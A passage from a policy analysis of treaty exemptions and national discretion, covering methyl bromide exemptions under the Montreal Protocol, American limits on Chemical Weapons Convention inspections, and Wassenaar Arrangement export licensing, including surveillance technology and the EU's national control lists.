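It was still unclear why a country with large stocks needed to produce more. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004 and 9,974 tonnes in 2005, according to figures the EPA had posted online by September 2006. The 2004 stocks were larger than the entire American exemption for 2005. Decision IX/6 allowed new production only where stocks were insufficient, but later decisions, such as Decision XVII/9, counted only the stocks that each government "has recognized to be available". A government could therefore strongly influence whether its own country met the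 condition.

There were some reasons not to count every tonne, since TEAP points out that stocks belong to private companies, which may hold them for emergencies, exempt uses or customers abroad. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, still challenged the EPA's exemption rule in court. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce.

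The stockpile also makes the decline in approvals harder to interpret because, as TEAP warns, users who draw on old stocks can request less without having adopted any substitute. But stocks could only delay the switch to substitutes. The 9,974 tonnes left in 2005 equalled less than a year and a half of American critical use at that year's rate, and the exemptions lasted another eleven years.

### An exemption with no cap and no expiry

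A quarantine treatment keeps out pests that a country does not have or has under official control. A pre-shipment treatment meets an official requirement that exports be free of pests. The EPA's example is fumigating nuts just before shipment because the destination country requires it. *Health risks in international container and bulk cargo transport* explains the exemption as a balance between two equally binding treaties. Without it, a country might have to choose between protecting the ozone layer and keeping out pests.

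Governments do not need to nominate these uses. No committee checks each one for substitutes, the parties set no limit, and countries only have to report their totals. Fifty-five of the 198 parties reported using the exemption in the decade covered by the Ozone Secretariat's 2024 report, and seventeen accounted for about 94 percent of consumption. In 2021, consumption was 5,922 tonnes in developing countries and 4,479 in developed ones, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2023). By 2024, according to TEAP, these figures had fallen to 5,251 and 2,752 tonnes. India, with 1,706 tonnes, and the United States, with about 1,600, were the largest consumers.

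Each country classifies its own uses, so a country can also widen the exemption. The United States is the only party that treats fumigating soil for nursery plants as a quarantine use. Other parties treated it as a controlled use and ended it through the critical-use process. TEAP reports that American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes of methyl bromide this way in 2009. It believes the amount has fallen since, but has no accurate figures. *Exceptional use* (Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston, 2026) examined California's pesticide records for 2016 to 2022 and found that soil and nursery fumigation were still the main uses in the four farming counties that used the most methyl bromide.

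Some fumigation has moved between countries. New Zealand cut its quarantine consumption from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly by arranging for India to fumigate logs in the ship's hold on arrival. TEAP suspects that similar moves explain part of the wider shift from developed exporters to developing importers. Nobody has measured the scale of this leakage, which took place between members of the treaty.

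Import rules, which depend on where a product is sold, can also work against the Protocol by requiring the use of a harmful chemical. India required exporters in Uruguay to treat logs with methyl bromide before shipping, and Uruguay's consumption of the chemical reached 142 tonnes in 2022, when those exports expanded.

### Was it the review or the substitutes?

Critical use fell almost to zero, while quarantine use fell by about a fifth. Most of the decline in critical use came from governments asking for less each year. The direct effect of the expert review was small, since between 2005 and 2025 the parties approved about 86 percent of the tonnage that governments nominated.

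Countries may have requested smaller critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide because substitutes were improving anyway. Substitutes are harder to introduce in quarantine, where a few surviving insects can start an infestation, so a common benchmark is that a treatment must kill 99.9968 percent of the pest. A log exporter also needs the importing government to accept a substitute, while a strawberry grower can switch once one works and is affordable. New Zealand has approved a newer fumigant, ethane dinitrile, for export logs, but its use still depends partly on whether trading partners accept it.

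The committee estimated that immediately available alternatives could have replaced 30 to 45 percent of quarantine and pre-shipment use in 2017 (Ozone Secretariat, 2019), and the later assessment put the figure at 30 to 40 percent. If quarantine and pre-shipment uses had faced the test in Decision IX/6, the experts would have had little basis for recommending exemptions for that share. Most of the other uses would probably have passed, at least at first. On these figures, the lack of review explains roughly a third of quarantine use at any one time, and the lack of substitutes explains most of the rest.

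The review probably matters more over a longer period, because finding substitutes depends partly on how hard people look for them. In 2005 the United States maintained that its growers had no feasible alternative to thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide. By 2017 it had no exemption. In the meantime, growers who wanted the chemical had to make their case repeatedly, and their government had to show that it was funding research. The treaty made no such demands of quarantine users.

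Nursery soil is the closest comparison because the chemical is used in nearly the same way under both exemptions. A Canadian strawberry nursery needed approval from the world's governments to use less than 3 tonnes, while American nurseries could use hundreds of times as much under a quarantine label without that approval. American growers may face different pests or stricter plant-health rules, but those differences are unlikely to explain why only Canada still needed the exemption. The quarantine classification itself probably kept much of this use going.

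On the other hand, several countries cut quarantine use without any review by the parties. The European Union ended all uses of methyl bromide in 2010. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014, but only 2 tonnes in 2023, after switching to heat treatment. In New Zealand, stricter limits on the gas in the air encouraged companies to capture it after fumigation, which doubled the cost of using it and made stripping the bark from logs competitive. A determined national regulator can therefore do much of what the treaty's committee did for critical uses. For more than a decade, though, such efforts barely changed the world total. (Trade was growing, and NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, cites preliminary data suggesting that quarantine use per unit of trade may have fallen.)

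The exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment uses remains in place. The Ozone Secretariat's 2024 report calls ending quarantine emissions the largest short-term gain still available for the ozone layer, and TEAP has suggested that the parties limit the exemption for pre-shipment uses, most of which have alternatives. Supply may shrink before the parties tighten the rules, because the only American producer has said it will stop making methyl bromide at the end of 2026, and the United States and India together account for more than three-quarters of world production.

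### The price of staying outside

An exemption matters less if a country can stay out of the treaty and still sell to the countries that joined. The Protocol's founders tried to prevent this with Article 4, which requires parties to ban trade in controlled substances with non-parties. A 1997 amendment extended the ban to methyl bromide. A non-party can avoid the ban only if the parties find that it complies with the treaty's controls.

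The ban hurts non-members more as more countries join. Suppose one of ten countries makes 10 units of a chemical, uses 4 and exports the other 6 equally to the other nine. If three of those nine have joined, it loses 2 units of exports by staying out. If all nine have joined, it loses all 6. A country that imports the chemical has a similar problem, because each new member may be one fewer supplier. Joining therefore becomes more attractive as others join, which reverses the usual incentive to stay out and benefit from their restraint.

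Membership is now universal, at 198 parties, but the trade ban is not the only reason. A country with a large home market could have stayed out and supplied itself. The Protocol also pays developing countries to comply through its Multilateral Fund, for which the parties agreed a package of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, as the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026. Developing countries also had ten more years to phase out methyl bromide. Membership figures alone cannot show how much of the participation is due to the threat of the trade ban rather than the money or the extra time.

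Article 4 does not restrict exempt uses by treaty members. A member that classifies a treatment as quarantine can still buy methyl bromide from other members, so it keeps both the chemical and the benefits of membership. The ban also doesn't cover crops grown with the gas. Until 2015, growers in Mexico could fumigate their soil without a critical-use exemption and sell their strawberries in the United States, where growers had needed an exemption since 2005. The tonnage figures do not show whether any farms moved as a result.

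### Illegal use and unexplained emissions

A legal supply of about 8,000 tonnes a year makes illegal use harder to detect, because the gas sold for quarantine is the same gas a farmer could inject into a field. The 1997 amendment requires countries to license imports and exports, but licensing cannot ensure that the gas is used legally once it crosses the border. TEAP reports surveys that found methyl bromide in sectors where neither exemption applied. It also estimates that parties hold perhaps 1,000 tonnes in stocks outside the reporting system.

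Atmospheric measurements suggest a larger gap. TEAP cites research that found between 4,000 and 9,000 tonnes of unexplained emissions a year in China, possibly more than reported global quarantine consumption. Smuggling or unreported fumigation could account for some of this, but so could other sources. *Pollution Characteristics and Assessment of Carcinogenic and Non-Carcinogenic Risks*, a study of air in one city in Sichuan, lists rapeseed cultivation, the burning of plant material and, before 2019, soil fumigation as plausible contributors.

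At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed stronger licensing, better data reporting and measures against illegal trade, but could not agree on a decision. They did agree that the methyl bromide committee should normally report only every two years.

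## The Chemical Weapons Convention: exemptions written into national law

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It allows almost no reservations, so the US Congress wrote limits on inspections into American law instead, and India soon did much the same. In this way the United States exempted itself, whereas under the Montreal Protocol it had to ask the other members for an exemption for each critical use of methyl bromide.

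### A treaty almost without reservations

Under Article XXII, the convention's articles "shall not be subject to reservations", and a country can reserve against an annex only if the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose (*Article XXII Reservations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The right to request an inspection of a suspicious site is in the articles, while detailed rules for inspectors, including rules on sampling, are in an annex. A country might therefore lawfully reserve against some details of sampling, but not against the duty to let inspectors in.

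The convention is probably this strict because its negotiators wanted every country to have the same duties. A paper from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that drafted the convention, calls the draft a "co-operative, non-discriminatory" instrument, meant to settle a global security problem "once and for all". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five countries keep their weapons. Few governments would give up a chemical arsenal if a rival could join the same treaty and keep inspectors out of some of its factories.

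The U.S. Senate (1997) objected to Article XXII's ban on reservations. The U.S. constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and the ban meant they could only accept or reject the whole text. The Senate therefore made the president inform the other parties that it kept its right to add reservations, "notwithstanding Article XXII". It also stated that American negotiators should not agree to such a ban again. It then approved the treaty subject to 28 "conditions", which Article XXII does not mention.

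### How the inspections work

The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and amounts that fit that use. Inspectors cannot check every toxic chemical, so negotiators drew up three lists, called schedules. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* describes Schedule 1 as warfare agents, such as sarin, and their ingredients, none of which has significant commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals are used commercially in small quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals in large ones.

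Each country must declare its weapons, its weapons factories and the industrial plants that make listed chemicals above certain amounts. It must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in nerve and blister agents. By November 2006, countries had declared 5,225 plants of this second kind.

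The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, then sends inspectors to monitor the storage and destruction of declared weapons and pay routine visits to a selection of industrial plants. To catch what a government has not declared, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2001 article by Tucker, says the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council has 41 members, so a suspected country needs 31 votes to block the inspection.

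A country under inspection can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by asking inspectors to use software that identifies only listed chemicals, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. The Reagan administration had wanted inspections "anywhere, anyplace, without a right of refusal", and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, expected the treaty to fall considerably short of that. But the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a briefing for Congress, found nothing in the treaty that lets a country refuse an inspection.

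### What Congress added

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approving the treaty with 7 conditions and 11 declarations in *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, but in September 1996 the treaty's supporters postponed the vote because they were unsure of winning it. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Clinton (1997) wrote in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that these conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern".

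One condition, which Congress repeated in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, bars sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to "any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". Inspectors carry their own instruments and need a laboratory only when the results on site are unclear. The treaty then provides for splitting the sample between at least two reference laboratories. Amy Smithson, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (1998), expected inspectors to need laboratory analysis only rarely. But they would need it when the results are in doubt, which is when other governments have most reason to want an answer from a laboratory outside the suspected country.

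Section 307 of the act goes further by letting the president "deny a request to inspect any facility" in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The section requires the president to act consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but it sets no other test and gives the OPCW no role in the decision. The debate was mostly about challenge inspections, but the wording also covers routine ones.

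Sections 402 and 403 exempt a mixture from reporting and routine inspections if it contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. Companies can measure the percentage by weight or by volume, whichever is lower. For example, a company with 1,000 tonnes of a mixture that is 79 percent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, does not have to report the 790 tonnes of triethanolamine it contains. Certain by-products in waste streams are also exempt, mainly to spare paper manufacturers, though critics told the Congressional Research Service that the wording was too broad and would rule out a useful sampling method.

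These exemptions reinforce each other. A foreign government that suspected a plant below the thresholds could still request a challenge inspection, because the thresholds do not apply to such inspections, but the president could refuse it.

The act also lets a site's owner refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a warrant. For a challenge inspection, this must be a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Tucker does not count the warrant requirement among the damaging exemptions, and it is easier to justify than the others because it comes from the constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The requirement could still stop an inspection if the requesting country's evidence was too thin, or too secret to show a judge.

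The US exemptions do not let anyone make chemical weapons, which is a crime under the same act. They limit what inspectors can see, which gives companies no reason to move production to the United States, so the usual worry about regulatory arbitrage hardly applies. They are also not true opt-outs, because they are purely national laws and do not change the country's treaty obligations. A president who used section 307 to block a valid inspection would probably put the United States in breach of the convention.

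### Who followed the American example

Before the act passed, Smithson warned that other countries would exploit any loopholes Congress created. In 2001, Tucker reported that India and Russia had taken steps to copy the American exemptions.

By then India had already passed *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, which lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection against India's national security or "economic interests". This power covers fewer sites than the American one but allows refusal on wider grounds. The act's chapter on inspections, which India's national authority for the treaty publishes as *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, also forbids sending samples to any laboratory "outside the territory of India". Most of these provisions took effect in July 2005.

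India's clause on samples is so close to the American one that India probably copied it, and Tucker wrote in 2007 that India and other members had emulated the American condition. India had denied for years that it had chemical weapons, however, and might have wanted a right of refusal even without the American example. Tucker named only India and did not repeat the point about Russia, so there is firm evidence of imitation for only one large country.

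European governments protested about a different problem, the late American declaration of chemical plants. It was due in 1997, but the United States did not submit it until May 2000. Tucker blames the slow passage of the act and a quarrel over which department should lead. Until the United States declared its plants, the OPCW could not routinely inspect them, and European companies received most of the visits. In 1999 the European states refused further inspections until the United States complied. Iran, which was also late, could point to the American example. The European protest may have sped up the declaration, although Congress had passed the act by then and the declaration was already under way.

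This episode is the closest the treaty came to the retaliation that Downs and colleagues thought deep agreements need. It happened when European companies were losing time and money because of American delay. The exemptions harmed no one as visibly in this way, which may explain why no comparable protest followed.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the OPCW had concerns about several parts of the American law, but its open dispute with the United States was over inspectors' access to plants. American officials defined the boundaries of a plant so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm that banned chemicals were absent. According to Tucker, the OPCW retaliated by repeatedly inspecting the same companies, though most of these companies had been willing to compromise.

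Members also agreed to rules that weakened inspections. They let host officials copy everything in an inspector's notebooks and computers, and confiscate recording equipment that the officials thought held data unrelated to the inspection. A 1997 rule lets a plant's hosts insist that inspectors use software that checks samples only against about 2,000 listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so the software would miss a newly invented nerve agent. Several members claimed that sampling at Schedule 2 plants was voluntary, although the treaty required it. In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial to make sampling at these plants more common.

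The OPCW was also short of money. When Tucker wrote in 2001, about two-thirds of members had not paid their regular dues, and the organization faced cutting industry inspections from 140 a year to 25. That cut alone would probably have reduced routine inspection more than all of the American exemptions, which were one of several causes of weak verification.

### The inspection nobody has requested

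A challenge inspection would be the main test of the president's power to refuse. But no member had requested one by early 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect, and none appears to have done so since. In July 2025 the OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness to carry one out.

By 2007 the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of breaking the treaty. One of the Senate's conditions requires the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently when there is persuasive evidence of a violation that threatens American security. But governments still make their accusations in other ways. FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page from an American think tank, reports that in February 2026 five European countries issued a joint statement accusing Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon.

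Tucker gives several reasons why governments are reluctant to request challenge inspections. A government may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify its request, and inspectors may find nothing if they don't know exactly where to look. The council may block the inspection. The request is also a hostile act, and the accused country may demand to inspect a sensitive site in return.

The exemptions mainly affect challenge inspections, in which one country requests an inspection of a site in another. If the United States asked to inspect an Iranian site and Iran asked to inspect an American one, the president could refuse. That power might make an American request safer, but it would also make the request less useful, because Iran could cite the American law and refuse too. Tucker therefore suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use the power while in office.

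This could help explain why the United States never requested a challenge inspection, but it is a poor explanation for why the other parties have not. The treaty now has 193 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, and most have no such law, as far as anyone has documented. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia even argued that a country must exhaust every form of consultation before requesting an inspection, which the treaty does not require. Challenge inspections would probably have gone unused without section 307, although the section makes it harder to start using them.

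### Was it the price of ratification?

Defenders of the exemptions can argue that the United States would not have joined without them. With all 100 senators voting, the treaty needed 67 votes and got 74, so it would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no. Supporters of an earlier version with fewer conditions had not dared to hold a vote on it, but the version with 28 conditions passed.

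Even Smithson, who opposed the exemptions, thought that the treaty would have been seriously undermined without American membership. The United States had more than 29,000 tonnes of chemical agents and Russia about 40,000, together nearly all of the stockpiles that members had declared by 2001. Russia ratified about six months after the United States, and might well have hesitated to disarm under a treaty that its main rival had rejected.

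The argument that exemptions were needed to win Senate approval is strongest for the bar on exporting samples, because the Senate made it a condition of approval. The power to refuse inspections was not among the 28 conditions. Congress enacted it, along with the reporting thresholds, about eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty. It may still have been part of the bargain, since Tucker says the Clinton administration had accepted the legislation in its deal with Senate leaders, and the Senate passed its version of the bill within a month of the ratification vote. But according to Smithson, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules. These institutions had the most to hide but were not insisting on an exemption, so the administration might have won approval with fewer concessions.

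A second defence is that the treaty worked anyway. Members destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which came to 72,304 tonnes according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student delegates. The United States finished last, in 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

The destruction of declared chemical weapons was a great achievement, but it is weak evidence that the exemptions were harmless. In 1985, before the treaty existed, Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. Inspectors watched declared weapons being destroyed at sites that governments had agreed to open, but the exemptions matter most when a government hides something.

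Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons stockpile, but hid part of it. In August 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, weapons experts from the old regime told the OPCW about undeclared items (OPCW, 2026). Inspectors could not visit safely until 2026, when they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The search for such weapons now has a more immediate problem, because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying them (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026).

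Syria kept chemical weapons for more than a decade while it was a member of the convention, and they were discovered because its government fell. Challenge inspections exist for cases like this. American law was not the reason the weapons stayed hidden, but section 307 gives any government that wants to refuse a challenge inspection a precedent to cite. Congress could repeal the section without reopening the treaty, but it has not done so.

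## The Wassenaar Arrangement: common lists, national licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political commitment among 42 governments, not a treaty. Its members share lists of arms and dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses, such as certain lasers and cameras. Exporters need a licence for anything on the lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members therefore need no law like the one Congress had to pass to keep the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors out of American sites.

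### From CoCom's veto to national discretion

Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was stricter. It began work in 1950 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. Like Wassenaar, it was informal, and its members issued their own licences. But a government that wanted to allow the sale of one of the more sensitive items to a communist country had to ask the committee for an exception, which any member could block. An American objection could therefore stop a French company from selling a listed computer to a Polish buyer.

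CoCom's members tolerated the veto because they could ask for exceptions, which they often did. In the 1970s the United States asked for more than any other member. The veto could stop only sales that governments knew about. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, both from CoCom member countries, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled equipment for milling ship propellers, after misdescribing it to their own countries' licensing officials.

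According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), CoCom's 17 members decided in November 1993 that its East-West focus no longer made sense, and they closed it on 31 March 1994. They kept applying its lists nationally while they negotiated a replacement. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks in 1995, and 33 states founded the new arrangement in July 1996. With Russia as a member, a veto like CoCom's would have let Moscow block American exports.

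The Arrangement's founding rules make each export decision "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Under the same rules, the Arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, so members have no common list of buyers to refuse. Members share the control lists, which they change only by consensus, and some information about what they have sold and refused to sell.

### Selling what another member has refused

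When a member refuses a licence for certain listed goods bound for a country outside the group, it notifies the other members. Under the rules, this notice "will not impose an obligation on other Participating States to deny similar transfers".

Suppose country A refuses in January to let a company sell a sensor to a foreign laboratory. In June, country B can still license one of its own companies to sell essentially the same sensor to the same laboratory. Because A's refusal is less than three years old, B must tell all the other members about its approval, but only if the sensor is on one of the two lists reserved for more sensitive dual-use goods. The notice is due within 60 days, and preferably within 30, so the sensor may already have arrived by the time B sends it.

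The rule is defensible because B may know the buyer better than A does, and if one refusal bound everybody, every member would have a veto, as under CoCom. B must at least disclose its choice to its partners. But A has lost a sale and the laboratory still has its sensor, so the rule gives careful governments a reason to be less careful. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often one member approves a sale that another refused.

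The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods goes further. Before a member state decides on a licence, it must check whether another has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, consult that state, which normally has ten working days to reply. It can still approve the sale, but it must then explain its decision to the others. One state can veto another's licence only when a company applies for an individual licence in one member state while the goods are in another. The second state's objection is then binding, except for exports of most goods to a short list of close partners.

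### Surveillance technology since 2013

This arrangement was tested when companies from several member states were selling spyware and network surveillance systems to repressive governments. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that a French company had supplied surveillance equipment to Libya's government and that a British-German group had offered spyware to Egypt's. France and the United Kingdom proposed new controls, and in December 2013 the members added two groups of products to the dual-use list.

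One entry covers systems that monitor internet traffic on the scale of a national network. It applies only to systems that extract and index the content of messages, let an operator search for a particular person, and map that person's contacts.

The other entry concerns "intrusion software", which evades detection or defeats the protections on a computer or phone to extract data or make the device run someone else's instructions. Members listed the systems used to create, deliver and operate this software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself, since listing it might have required a traveller with an infected laptop to get an export licence.

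The EU put both entries into its list at the end of 2014, so they applied in all its member states at once. The United States took more than eight years to apply them. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have gone beyond the common text, with a presumption of refusal for some products that exploit unknown software flaws. It drew hundreds of comments, many hostile. Security researchers pointed out that they would need a licence to tell a foreign software company about a flaw in its product, or even to discuss one with a colleague abroad.

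The department did not finalise the rule. Instead, the United States went back to the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American controls took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work. Many of the products already needed a licence because they contained encryption, so the gap in controls was smaller than it might appear from the dates. The delay also led to a better text for all members. But no other member could make the United States act sooner, which shows how much freedom a member keeps after agreeing to a new entry.

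Once a product is listed, the national licensing office decides whether to license its export. In 2017 the Dutch news site De Correspondent and its partners asked EU governments for their decisions on surveillance exports. Those that answered had granted 317 licences and refused 14, about 4 percent of the total. Some large exporting countries did not answer. A low refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because companies often ask officials informally first and don't file applications they expect to fail.

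Italy's treatment of the spyware company Hacking Team shows how far one licensing office's view can shift. In 2015 Italy gave the company a global licence, which covered many destinations at once. That July, hackers published the company's internal files, including evidence of sales to Sudan and Ethiopia. In the spring of 2016 the Italian government revoked the licence and required separate approval for each sale outside the EU, although the common list had not changed.

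There is little evidence that companies have moved to get export licences more easily. The best-documented move is that of Intellexa, the group behind the spyware Predator, which shifted its main operations from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating its surveillance van in 2019. Greece later confirmed that it had licensed the company to export to Madagascar. But easier licensing is at most one possible motive for the move, because the police were investigating the interception of communications inside Cyprus, and the same EU export rules applied in both countries.

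Other claims are even weaker evidence of arbitrage. The rapporteur for the European Parliament's spyware inquiry described Cyprus and Bulgaria as export hubs for the industry, which is an allegation about how officials there used their discretion. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged former managers of the German spyware company FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence. If the prosecutors are right, the managers broke the rule rather than using the freedom it allows. A company could also start in a country outside the arrangement. Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, is not a member, although it has adopted similar controls, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS.

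The EU's 2021 regulation was meant to cover surveillance products missing from the common list. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if officials warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. Member states can also require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. By May 2026, ten of the 27 had done so, including Italy but not France, Germany, Greece or Cyprus. Germany and Spain have separate national controls on the monitoring centres that police use for wiretaps. Common warnings also depend on unanimity, since the Commission can publish one about a product only if all 27 member states want it to.

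### One member can block the list

Any member can block a new entry to the common list, although none can block another member's exports. Russia has used this power since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls the Russian veto arguably the most significant challenge facing the export-control groups to which Russia belongs.

The other members cannot expel Russia because, according to CSIS, the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's vote. Updating the control list was slow even before the war, since members hold one plenary a year and a new technology could take up to three years to be added.

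Russia has not blocked every change to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 members updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer mattered militarily. Members therefore still maintain the lists, while the disputed proposals concern new technologies, such as quantum computers and advanced semiconductors. Members still discuss these in Vienna, and SIPRI points out that several governments have since written measures they first discussed there into their national controls.

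Russia's veto also affected EU law. The EU regulation ties changes in the common EU list to commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) objected that this allowed a country outside the EU to hold up an update of the EU's own list.

### National lists, and borrowing a neighbour's

Governments responded with lists of their own. Spain adopted one in May 2023 that covered quantum computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and the Netherlands followed in June with one covering chip-making equipment. CSIS records similar steps in 2024 by France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Japan and Norway, among others. These governments also used national discretion, but to make the rules stricter, which members may do because the common list is a minimum.

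Within the EU, exporters can get around a stricter national list because goods move freely between member states. In the Commission's hypothetical example, a Spanish company cannot get a licence to export a product outside the EU. It sells the product to a customer in a member state without the same control, and the customer legally exports it from there. The Spanish control moves business elsewhere without stopping the export. The Commission also feared that this might deter governments from adopting useful controls.

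Article 10, one of two partial remedies in the 2021 regulation, lets one member state apply another's national list. The state that wrote the list notifies it to the Commission, which publishes it in an official compilation. An exporter elsewhere in the EU then needs a licence for a listed item only if its own government has told it that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. In early 2024 the Commission found that most member states applied the published lists, or planned to, through such individual warnings. The state that wrote the list may not learn whether any other state is applying it.

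The other remedy, in Article 11, applies in the member state where the goods start. That state can require a licence for their sale to another member state if the seller or the authorities know that the goods will leave the EU unprocessed, and if exporting them directly would have required a licence. Fourteen states have adopted this power in some form, but Spain, the country in the Commission's example, has not.

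The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), published in May, lists the national measures that governments have reported. The table shows how many states have taken up each of the main powers.

| Power under the EU regulation | Effect on exporters | Member states (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Control unlisted goods for public security or human rights | Stricter | 19 |
| Stop unlisted goods in transit | Stricter | 17 |
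| Require a licence if the exporter suspects a weapons-related or certain military uses | Stricter | 16 |
| Control brokers who arrange sales of unlisted goods | Stricter | 15 |
| Require a licence for sales to another member state when the goods will leave the EU | Stricter | 14 |
| Require a licence if the exporter suspects that a surveillance product will serve repression | Stricter | 10 |
| Issue national general licences | Looser | 8 |

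These figures include Belgium in four rows where only some of its regions have acted. They leave Croatia out of the last row because it has not used its power. A general licence lets any exporter that meets its conditions ship certain goods without individual approval. Germany has thirteen general licences and France has eight. Cyprus, Malta and Portugal use none of the powers in the table.

Of those 19 states, ten reported only a law that allows the government to impose controls. The other nine had imposed controls on specific goods, but their choices differ widely. Italy requires a licence for aircraft piston engines bound for Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. Lithuania bans a long list of goods, including ball bearings and telephones, from leaving the EU through its road border crossings.

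Member states can borrow even fewer of each other's lists. The compilation published in July contained lists from only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Germany's list takes up several pages of the information note and includes quantum computers, but publication there has no legal effect in other member states. The procedure for sharing national controls therefore covers only a small part of what governments control.

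### The EU's "500 series"

The EU closed much of the gap in 2025 by reading its own regulation generously. The European Commission (2025) explained that on 23 May all the member states had told it that they accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Arrangement itself had not agreed to these items. The Commission nevertheless treated the member states' shared commitment as a sufficient basis for changing the EU list. (Cyprus has never joined the Arrangement, so only 26 of the 27 could accept anything as members.)

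The new entries, numbered in a separate "500 series", took effect on 15 November 2025. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes them as the first on the EU list for emerging technologies that the international groups had not agreed on. A company in any member state now needs a licence to export these items from the EU, so exporters can no longer avoid the control by selling through a neighbouring member state. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom adopted similar entries a month later.

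Finland's experience shows how national lists can lead to a common one. Finland wrote its own list into a law that took effect in September 2024. By May 2026 the EU's additions had replaced all but four of the Finnish entries, and had partly replaced one of those four. The common entries came about two and a half years after Spain's first list. During that time the stricter states bore the commercial cost of acting first, but they also gave the others something specific to agree on. Exporters had reasons to want a common list too. CSIS cites a German engineering association that urged governments to adopt the blocked proposals despite Russia's veto, and an American business group that worried about small companies facing conflicting national rules.

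Member states share a common list, but each still decides on its own licences. Two states can now read the same entry for a quantum computer and reach different conclusions about the same buyer.

### The American framework of September 2024

The United States had already found a way to reward countries for matching its controls. On 6 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department's export-control office, added items to its list and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. It also created an exception that lets exporters ship eligible items to and among countries with equivalent controls without applying for a licence.

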